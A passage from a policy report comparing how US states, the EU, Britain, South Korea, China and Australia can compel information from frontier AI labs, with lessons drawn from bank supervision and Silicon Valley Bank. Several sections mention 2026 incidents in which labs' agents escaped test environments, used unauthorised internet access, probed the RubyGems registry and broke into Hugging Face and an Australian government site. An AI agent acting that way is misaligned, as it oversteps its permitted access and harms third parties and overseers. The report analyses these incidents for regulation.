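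Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not produced a national rule, and that states can learn from one another in the meantime. Brookings describes California as starting with transparency to build evidence for later regulation. New York then shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added the audits that California and New York had dropped. In late 2025, Republican and Democratic attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia urged Congress not to block state AI laws.

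A federal law that set up a single office for incident reports, with power to investigate, would improve on three offices without that power. But if the law copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, it would cancel Illinois's audits before the first had taken place. States could also reduce the duplication themselves. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that they exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

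President Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he supported a "minimally burdensome" national policy and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with it. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the department would have to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Arguing that SB 53 interferes with interstate commerce would be difficult after the Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). That decision upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. By February 2026, the law firm Mintz (2026) had seen no public sign that the department's new AI Litigation Task Force had acted against any state law.

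In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In early December 2026 no federal law had yet overridden the three statutes, and New York had opened registration for large developers. Even if Congress passes such a law, attorneys general may keep their consumer-protection powers, which apply to every industry, unless the law restricts those too. The Super Intelligence Force's review of federal AI policy is due about six weeks after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

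## What can the European Union and other governments demand?

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a law written for companies that train general-purpose AI models, and an office to enforce it. The AI Act's duties for these companies began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

The Act calls a company that develops such a model and puts it on the market a *provider*. Every provider must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Systemic risk is roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU, and the Act presumes it in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states'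 threshold. The duties apply to companies regardless of their revenue, including foreign companies that offer models in Europe.

### From a warning to a fine

Article 90 lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. According to the European Commission, the panel has 60 experts, most of them academics, who serve renewable two-year terms. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about incidents in which labs lost control of their models. The Commission has not said that an alert followed. The AI Office can use its other powers without waiting for an alert.

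*Article 91* lets the European Commission request the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. The Commission must state its purpose and set a deadline, but it does not have to suspect a violation. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

Some EU laws distinguish a *simple request* from a *request by decision*. Under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, the Commission can fine a company for a false answer to either kind, but for not answering only if it made the request by formal decision. The AI Act's text does not make this distinction. It obliges providers to supply what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply. In practice, the Commission seems to be following the older two-step approach.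 Its first requests were titled "Simple request for information", as Mätzler reports, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a second request as the step that allows the Commission to fine a company for not answering.

If a developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without asking for documents first. In both cases it must consult a board of member states' representatives, and it may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

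An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 lets the Commission require a lab to open up a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can also ask for evaluators to be able to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model. Evaluators can get all the access that the lab's own staff have, and possibly more. The Commission can tell the lab to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, because a lab that could see the test questions might prepare the model for them.

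The American testers at CAISI need a lab's permission for all of this. But suitable experts may be harder to find in Europe. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert had with an AI provider during at least the previous 12 months, and many of the most experienced testers of frontier models gained that experience by working for the labs.

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Although these are called requests, a provider that refuses can be fined. If a provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, under the third paragraph of *Article 93, EU AI Act*, in a process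 that resembles an FTC settlement.

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the same two limits. For a lab with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of its turnover.

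The maximum fine is the same whether a lab breaks a safety duty, misleads the Commission or refuses access to a model. A large lab therefore risks a large fine if it refuses to cooperate, whereas defying the FTC's orders for studies would cost it little. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

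These articles do not let officials search a lab's offices or make its staff testify under oath. If an engineer ignored a warning, the FTC could question the engineer, whereas the AI Office would probably get a written answer prepared by the company's lawyers. The AI Office is also small for the job. Before its enforcement powers began, it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

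### What the Commission has asked for so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Some accounts place them in September, perhaps because on 1 September Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported a written statement by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The August date is more reliable because Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, gives the exact day, and Virkkunen told Euractiv that week that the requests had gone out.

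She described two sets of questions. The first went to some developers of the most advanced models and concerned their safety practices:

- how they protect their models, physically and digitally, from theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen did not name the companies. Some developers received no request because the Commission had already been talking to them closely.

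The second set of requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data. These requests account for the figure of more than 30 in MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. There are fewer than 30 frontier labs, and the Commission's safety questions went to a smaller group.

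The safety questions were closer to supervision than to investigation, because they concerned how labs normally work and the Commission could ask them without accusing anyone. In October the focus moved towards the summer's break-ins. On 9 October Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In Dublin on 14 October, again without naming a company, she promised "all necessary steps" to make companies comply, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

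That day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU "is investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, and that the AI Office had judged the documents they supplied voluntarily to be insufficient. The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, although "investigating" is a reasonable description in everyday speech. Opening proceedings is a separate legal step towards a fine, and the implementing regulation lets the Commission use its powers to obtain information before taking it.

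In early December a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays this statement from Bloomberg, which also reported that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission sent the requests in October and wanted more detail on the break-ins and on whether any EU-based organisation was among the victims. Those questions go beyond the August list, so this was probably a second round of requests.

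### Should OpenAI have reported RubyGems?

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
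- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is broader than the American states' definition of a critical safety incident. A break-in that exposed Europeans' personal data might qualify in the EU, because data protection is a fundamental right there. But the EU definition still requires actual harm, so it leaves out near-misses. It also sets no threshold for "serious" harm to property.

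The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, fills some of these gaps. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. It adds cyberattacks and the theft of model weights to the events that signatories report and sets deadlines for the first report.

| If the model's involvement led to | First report due after the company learns of it |
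|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but not an earlier event involving RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download Ruby code. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May. They said the agents had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw.

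Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) likewise states that the Act required a report. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the AI Office knew about the incident, was in contact with OpenAI, and had received no formal report. Euractiv itself noted that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

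On the facts made public so far, OpenAI has a reasonable defence under the Act. Even if the researchers are right about the attempted exploit, nobody has shown that it caused serious harm. OpenAI's defence is weaker under the code of practice, because a cyberattack can count as a serious breach, although a failed attempt may not. A regulator would still want to know about an attempt, because a successful attack on a registry like RubyGems could have put malicious code into the software of everyone who downloaded from it.

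OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board. Euractiv inferred that the company might be interpreting the duty to cover only the most serious cases. As in the American states, the lab is the first to decide whether an event must be reported. Officials could question OpenAI's decision in this case only because outsiders had found the event.

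Fining OpenAI over the RubyGems incident could also be difficult because it happened in May, when the reporting duty already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI could object to a penalty for conduct before August. The Commission could answer that a company that still has not reported an incident is still breaking the rule. Neither argument would prevent officials from demanding information now.

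### Models that are still being tested

Most of the summer's break-ins happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* shows that the definition of a provider depends on the same phrase. It also reproduces the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before release.

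Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. On a strict reading, a model that no customer can use is not yet a product, even if it affects other people's computers.

The Commission takes a wider view. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The Act gives this view some support. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would add little if everything before release were exempt. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, and it can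 learn this before training ends.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test met this description once an agent reached the internet. That argument looks weak. The Act uses the phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, in which a company collects data on how a system performs its intended task, and nobody at OpenAI meant to test an agent on Hugging Face.

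The implementing regulation might also support the Commission's power over unreleased models. It allows urgent interim measures on preliminary evidence of a violation, in particular to prevent a general-purpose model from being made available on the market. A power to stop a first release would be pointless if officials had no power over unreleased models. But the wording could also refer to further sales of a model already on the market, and an implementing regulation cannot give the Commission more power than the Act does. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this is the Commission's side of an unsettled question.

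The labs' argument is weaker for any model that was already on sale in Europe when they tested it, because the exemptions end at release. The AI Office can also still question OpenAI and Anthropic about their released models, because both are providers and it can ask for whatever it needs to judge their compliance. If a lab uses the same test environment for all its models, the security of that environment is relevant to whether the lab manages the risks of the models it sells. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That is probably the Commission's best case. The Commission would find it harder to punish a lab for not reporting what an unreleased model did.

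Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, is more doubtful about what the powers would achieve, because a lab told to withdraw a model can reply that it has already shut that model down and switched to another. Pandit wants regulators to state what they could require instead, such as cutting a test system off from the internet until the lab has fixed the problem.

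Other European laws depend less on whether a model is on the market. National data-protection regulators can demand information and enter premises if a company mishandles personal data. Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks while OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks. These regulators have been able to act against AI labs for longer than the AI Office has, but only where personal data is involved.

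### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the best-regarded testers in any government, but no statutory powers. It cannot demand access to a model or punish a lab that refuses, so Anthropic could withhold Claude Mythos 5.1 from it.

Two British regulators can compel answers on narrower subjects. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 against search engines and services where users share content. It can send a company an information notice and require the company to pay for a report by an outside expert, a tool bank supervisors also use. If the company refuses to comply, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Giving Ofcom false information can be a crime, and a senior manager named in the company's response may be personally liable.

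The data-protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office, can send information notices about the use of personal data. A company that ignores one can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. A law passed in 2025 also gave the regulator the power to make people attend interviews, a power the EU's AI Office lacks.

Both regulators have opened investigations involving a frontier lab's model. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating the social network X after users made sexualised images of real people with Grok, xAI's chatbot. In February the data-protection regulator began investigating both X and xAI. These inquiries concerned illegal content and personal data. Neither regulator could easily use its powers to ask how a lab tests for biological-weapons risk, or why an agent escaped from a test.

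### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of AI systems that were trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and meet some further criteria must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

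If the ministry suspects a violation or receives a complaint, it can demand documents and send officials into a company's offices to inspect its records. It can then order the company to stop or correct the violation. This gives Korean officials a legal right of entry that the EU's AI Office does not have over model providers. But a foreign lab's engineers and computers are mostly abroad, so officials might not learn much from visiting its Seoul office.

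The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not impose fines and would open investigations only in exceptional cases, such as a death. There is no publicly known case of these powers being used against a frontier lab.

South Korea's privacy regulator has done more. In 2023 it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, after a bug exposed the personal details of 687 people in the country. In February 2025, on the regulator's advice, DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app there for about two months.

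### China

Since August 2023, China has required any generative AI service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it launches. In practice this includes general chatbots. Companies test their models against large sets of questions, many about politically forbidden content, and local and national officials review the results. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

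After launch, the authorities can inspect a provider at any time within their remit. Article 19 of the 2023 rules requires the company to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, how people labelled the data, and how its algorithms work, and to give inspectors technical help. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are subject to both licensing and supervision whenever they offer a chatbot to the public. The authorities do not normally publish their findings, so outsiders cannot tell how closely inspectors examine dangerous capabilities.

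The rules also have a gap much like Europe's, because they do not apply to an organisation that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore do not cover a Chinese lab's internal models, although the government has other ways to pressure a domestic company. American labs do not officially offer their chatbots in mainland China, so Chinese inspectors have had little occasion to question those labs.

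### Australia

Australia has no law on frontier AI. In December 2025 its government decided to rely on existing laws instead of introducing the mandatory safeguards it had been considering. It also decided to set up an AI safety institute to advise on those laws. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare statistics site, officials had no AI regulator to call on.

Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI's email, so the known response depended largely on the company's cooperation. The documents later tabled in parliament came from the government's files, so they showed how officials had handled the email but not what OpenAI's logs contained. No compulsory demand to OpenAI over the breach is publicly known.

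Australian agencies have some powers that could apply. The privacy commissioner can require documents and answers when investigating a suspected misuse of personal information, but OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records. Police can investigate unauthorised access to a computer as a crime, but they would have to prove intent, which is difficult if the company did not know what its agent was doing.

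Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has already compelled a frontier lab's parent company to answer questions. In March 2024 it sent legal notices to Google and five other services about terrorist and extremist material. Google reported that over about 11 months it received 258 user complaints about suspected AI-generated terrorist content made with Gemini, and 86 about suspected child-abuse material. The public learned these figures because eSafety used its legal power to obtain them and published them in 2025.

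## What does bank supervision show?

American bank examiners can read a bank's records without suspecting wrongdoing. Since 1864, federal law has let them examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Banks lend out money that depositors can withdraw at any time, so a badly run bank can ruin its customers, frighten other banks' depositors and drain the public fund that insures deposits. Three federal agencies do most of the supervision: the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

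### Examiners, ratings and findings

Outsiders rarely see this work, but after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision of the bank and released documents that it normally keeps confidential. They show how a team of examiners follows a large bank. In what the Federal Reserve calls continuous monitoring, the team holds regular meetings and reads internal reports. It also examines one subject at a time, such as internal audit. In a *horizontal* examination, supervisors examine several banks on the same subject and compare them.

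Each year supervisors grade banks under the CAMELS system, from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners have to use judgement to set the overall grade because it is not an average of the six. A poor grade can stop a bank from buying other companies or entering new businesses, without a court case or a fine.

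When examiners find a problem, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". Supervisors can escalate if the bank does not fix the problem.

| Step | Effect on the bank | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory or spoken observation | A warning only | The bank and its supervisors |
| Matter requiring attention, or immediate attention | The bank must fix the problem | The bank and its supervisors |
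| Lower rating | Possible limits on acquisitions and new business | The bank and its supervisors |
| Memorandum of understanding | The bank agrees to a written plan, which courts cannot enforce | The bank and its supervisors |
| Written agreement or cease-and-desist order | Binding duties, with fines for breaking them | The public |

Supervisors can skip steps, and a public order can be severe. In 2018, after a scandal over accounts Wells Fargo's staff had opened without customers' permission, the Fed barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its controls. The Fed lifted the limit in June 2025.

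### Why the findings stay secret

Federal rules treat ratings and findings as the agency's property, so a bank cannot publish even a good rating. Secrecy makes managers more willing to speak frankly to examiners. It also prevents runs, in which depositors hear bad news and rush to withdraw their money. But it also keeps outsiders from judging whether supervisors are doing their job. The public saw Silicon Valley Bank's ratings and supervisory letters only because the Fed made an exception after the bank failed.

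The argument about frankness applies to AI labs too, since Hoefer warned that candid incident reports could become evidence in court. The argument about runs is much weaker, because a lab won't collapse overnight when customers cancel their subscriptions. A supervisor would have reason to withhold details that would be dangerous to disclose, such as how a lab protects a model's weights, but it could still publish how many findings each lab had open and how old they were.

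### Stress tests

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first. A bank with $100 of assets and $8 of capital can lose $8 before it owes more than it owns. In a stress test, the Fed sets figures for a hypothetical severe recession, such as unemployment and house prices, and uses models to estimate how much each large bank would lose. The result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold, and the Fed publishes it under the bank's name. In the first such test, in 2009, the Fed examined the 19 largest banking companies and told ten of them to add a total of $75 billion in capital.

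The Fed finalised changes to its tests of banks on 30 September 2026 and will now publish its models and scenarios for comment every year, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). This will let outsiders find mistakes in the models, but it will also make it easier for banks to arrange their assets to score well. The EU has chosen more secrecy for its AI evaluations, letting its evaluators work without the lab logging what they do.

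### Experts the company pays for

British regulators can make a bank pay for an investigation of itself. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's supervisors can order a report by a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, consultancy or law firm. The regulator sets the questions. It can approve an expert the bank proposes or, since 2013, hire one directly, and the bank pays in both cases. The bank and its contractors must help the expert.

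This gives a small regulator access to skills it could not afford to keep on staff. But the public may wait a long time for the result. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority commissioned a report on how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The experts finished in 2016, but the regulator published only summaries. A parliamentary committee released the full text in 2018.

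Illinois's audits of AI labs will give officials less control, because the lab chooses the auditor and the state normally gets a redacted copy. The collapse of the American energy trader Enron in December 2001 shows the danger of letting a company choose its auditor. Enron had hidden debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, so Andersen risked losing a lot of income if it objected.

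Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from a listed company's managers to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years, by checking a selection of their audits. In 39% of the audits it checked in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

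Inspection does seem to change how auditors behave. Some governments have blocked the board from inspecting audit firms in their countries. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies that were open to inspection with those that were not. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. But staff at KPMG obtained the board's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect and improved the files for those audits beforehand. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the resulting charges. An inspector of AI auditors would also have to keep its inspection plans secret.

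### Does supervision make banks safer?

Supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them, so simply comparing banks that get more attention with those that get less could make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by using differences between the Fed's 12 districts. A bank among the five largest in one district might rank near the middle in another. Records of supervisors' hours showed that the top-ranked banks in each district got more attention, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. The paper matches these banks with similar ones in other districts that ranked lower.

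The banks that got more attention from supervisors had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they suffered less in industry downturns. They grew just as fast and were just as profitable. In an earlier version of the work, Hirtle and colleagues looked at share prices and found that lower risk came with lower returns, so the added safety may have cost shareholders some money.

This is good evidence that extra supervision reduces ordinary banking risk. Because it compares more supervision with less, it cannot show what would happen with none. It also doesn't show how well supervisors prevent a rare collapse. Other research also suggests that supervision helps. Bisetti (2023) found that American bank holding companies lost value when the Fed monitored them less, which suggests that supervisors do some of the monitoring of managers that shareholders would otherwise have to do themselves.

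Who supervises a bank also matters. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks. These examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed in advance, so a bank's condition does not determine who examines it next. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Where state examiners were more lenient, banks failed more often. The researchers attributed the difference between the two groups mainly to how much weight each gave the local economy, and partly to resources. They found no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of being hired by the banks.

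These findings weaken the case for leaving AI labs to a single state's supervisors, who may consider local jobs, as California did when it bargained for OpenAI to keep its headquarters there. They also show that examiners using the same manual can reach different conclusions. AI has no comparable manual, so examiners' conclusions would probably differ more.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put most of the new deposits into long-term securities. In 2022 interest rates rose, the securities lost value and customers began to withdraw cash. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold and said it needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, and California's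 regulator closed it that day.

The bank had 31 open findings, about triple the number at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve. The dates in the review show that 15 had been open for more than a year and seven for more than two. Twelve were matters requiring "immediate" attention, and the oldest of those dated from June 2020.

Few of the findings concerned what destroyed the bank. Thirteen were about computer systems, data or information security. Six, all from November 2021, were about liquidity. Only one was about interest rates, and supervisors issued it less than four months before the bank failed. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, counted 54 findings since 2019 and said that none required the bank to address its core financial risks. That is a little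 harsh, because the liquidity findings covered the bank's emergency funding plan and its stress tests. But in those findings supervisors told the bank to improve its planning and did not directly order it to hold more cash.

Supervisors' ratings of the bank were less reliable than their findings. They rated its liquidity as "strong" every year from 2017 to 2021. One measure they commonly used counted its deposits as stable funding, although most were in large, uninsured accounts that customers could empty quickly. In April 2022, when the bank was in breach of an internal limit on interest-rate risk, its managers changed the model's assumptions about deposits instead of reducing the risk. Later that year, they responded to failed liquidity tests partly by adopting less cautious assumptions.

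### Why nobody acted

Late in 2021, the Fed's new team for the bank considered rating its governance as deficient. Officials decided they lacked support because another team had called the bank satisfactory only a few months before. They lowered the rating in August 2022 and began to write a memorandum of understanding. More than seven months later, the memorandum was still a draft. The San Francisco Fed, the Fed's Board in Washington and California's regulator all had to agree on the text, and officials wondered whether to wait for the next examinations.

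Staff told the reviewers that after 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising one, though no written policy required this. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect a memorandum about its technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it. The hours scheduled for supervising the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing rapidly. Yet the Board's staff rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks as "strong" for 2022.

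The Fed's reviewers also blamed weaker rules. A 2018 law and the Fed's decisions under it delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years. Under the old rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and would have had to act. Starling, a consulting firm that Bowman commissioned to conduct a new review, rejected this explanation. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports Starling's conclusion that supervisors knew or should have known of the weaknesses by March 2022, and that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk a mistake. A second instalment blamed the split of authority between Washington and the regional Reserve Banks; even people who had held Bowman's job disagreed about its powers.

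The sponsors of both reviews had a stake in the findings. The 2023 review criticised policies from before its sponsor, Michael Barr, took office. Bowman, who sponsored the other review, had voted for the deregulation in question, as senators pointed out in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The Fed did not release Starling's full report with the September findings. According to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026), the first instalment mainly assessed three earlier government reviews.

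The two explanations are compatible. Supervisors had the power to act in 2022 and didn't use it, and stricter liquidity rules would have reduced the harm from their hesitation. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the Fed's internal watchdog, also found that the supervisory approach had not kept up with Silicon Valley Bank's growth. The rating that supervisors sent the bank in May 2021 was based on work from the previous autumn. AI labs change faster than banks, so a report based on equally old work could describe models that a lab no longer uses.

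### What American regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

Bowman (2026) concluded in *Supervision and regulation* that bank supervisors had been writing too many findings about the wrong things. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told staff, in published principles, to concentrate on material financial risks. Staff then reviewed every open finding, and Bowman told Congress that many concerned procedures or paperwork. The banking agencies also proposed replacing subjective judgements of a bank's management with factors that examiners can measure. Meanwhile the Fed reduced its supervision division by about 30%.

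On 27 August 2026 the OCC and FDIC issued a rule defining an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal basis for many enforcement orders. The practice must depart from accepted standards of prudence. It must also be likely to materially harm the bank's finances, create a material risk of loss to the insurance fund, or have already done damage. The rule, which also set common standards for issuing findings, took effect on 2 November (Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026)). The Fed did not join it but adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026)). The OCC also published its manual on these findings for the first time (Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026)), so banks and critics can now see how the system is supposed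 to work.

The Fed also changed who makes supervisory decisions. It is reorganising supervision into five regions, each with one leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Examination teams must now send supervision leaders a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act.

The clearer lines of authority and the monthly reports directly address the delays at Silicon Valley Bank. The stricter standard for findings is riskier. It should push examiners toward dangers like the bank's bond losses, but examiners had been slow partly because they were asked for more proof. Their earlier warnings were findings about process. In November 2021 they criticised the bank's planning for a cash shortage, and in May 2022 they criticised its risk management, months before they issued a finding on interest rates.

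A standard based on likely material harm would be even harder to meet for AI labs. When OpenAI's staff saw agents using unauthorised internet access in May 2026, nobody outside the company had reported any damage. A supervisor who had to show that serious harm was likely might have waited to act, and the agents broke into Hugging Face about six weeks later.

### Which tools would work on an AI lab

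Bank supervisors can measure both a bank's risks and its means of absorbing them in money, but there is no agreed measure of how much danger an AI lab can safely take on. Supervisors can also learn from a long record of bank failures, including more than 500 in the United States between 2008 and 2015. No AI lab has yet caused a catastrophe from which others could learn the warning signs. Researchers can compare hundreds of banks, but only a handful of frontier labs. The government also has an obvious financial justification for inspecting banks' books because it insures their deposits.

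Some of the tools depend on such a number. A 1991 law ties a bank's treatment to its capital, and regulators must generally take over a bank within 90 days once its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for labs, and a stress test with a pass mark faces the same difficulty. Ratings would be unreliable too, since even experienced examiners with financial data rated Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity as strong. A bad rating system could be worse than none if it led officials to put off acting, as the old rating did at that bank.

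A drill would be more practical. A supervisor could tell a lab, without warning, that one of its agents had escaped from a test, and time how long staff took to find the right logs, cut the connection and identify who was affected. The drill wouldn't measure how dangerous the lab's models are, but it would measure the lab's response, and the response was a large part of what went wrong in the summer of 2026.

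Examiners can use standing access to records and staff without a way to measure safety. An examiner who read OpenAI's internal messages in May could have asked why agents had reached the internet, without first calculating the chance of a disaster. Horizontal examinations also look well suited to a small industry. Anthropic, Google and Meta all had trouble with tests involving the same contractor, Irregular. An official who asked each lab how it checked that test networks were closed could have spotted differences in their methods and passed one lab's discovery to the others. However, Wills's case for supervising labs, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, reserves this kind of discretion for problems that no other form of regulation can solve.

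Skilled-person reviews would be the easiest to apply to AI labs, because each covers a narrow question of fact. A regulator might ask whether a lab's biological-weapons filters were running on every platform, or who saw a particular alert. The main obstacle is finding experts who do not depend on the labs for other work. The regulator should therefore choose the expert, and the lab should pay.

Findings with deadlines would also work, as long as someone enforces the deadlines. Officials can check whether a lab has closed a network connection even if they can't tell how much safer the lab has become. Silicon Valley Bank's problems stayed on a private list for years because no deadline forced a decision. A law for AI labs could set one. Once a serious finding was 90 days overdue, the supervisor would have to restrict the activity, publish the finding or give the legislature a written reason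 for doing neither.

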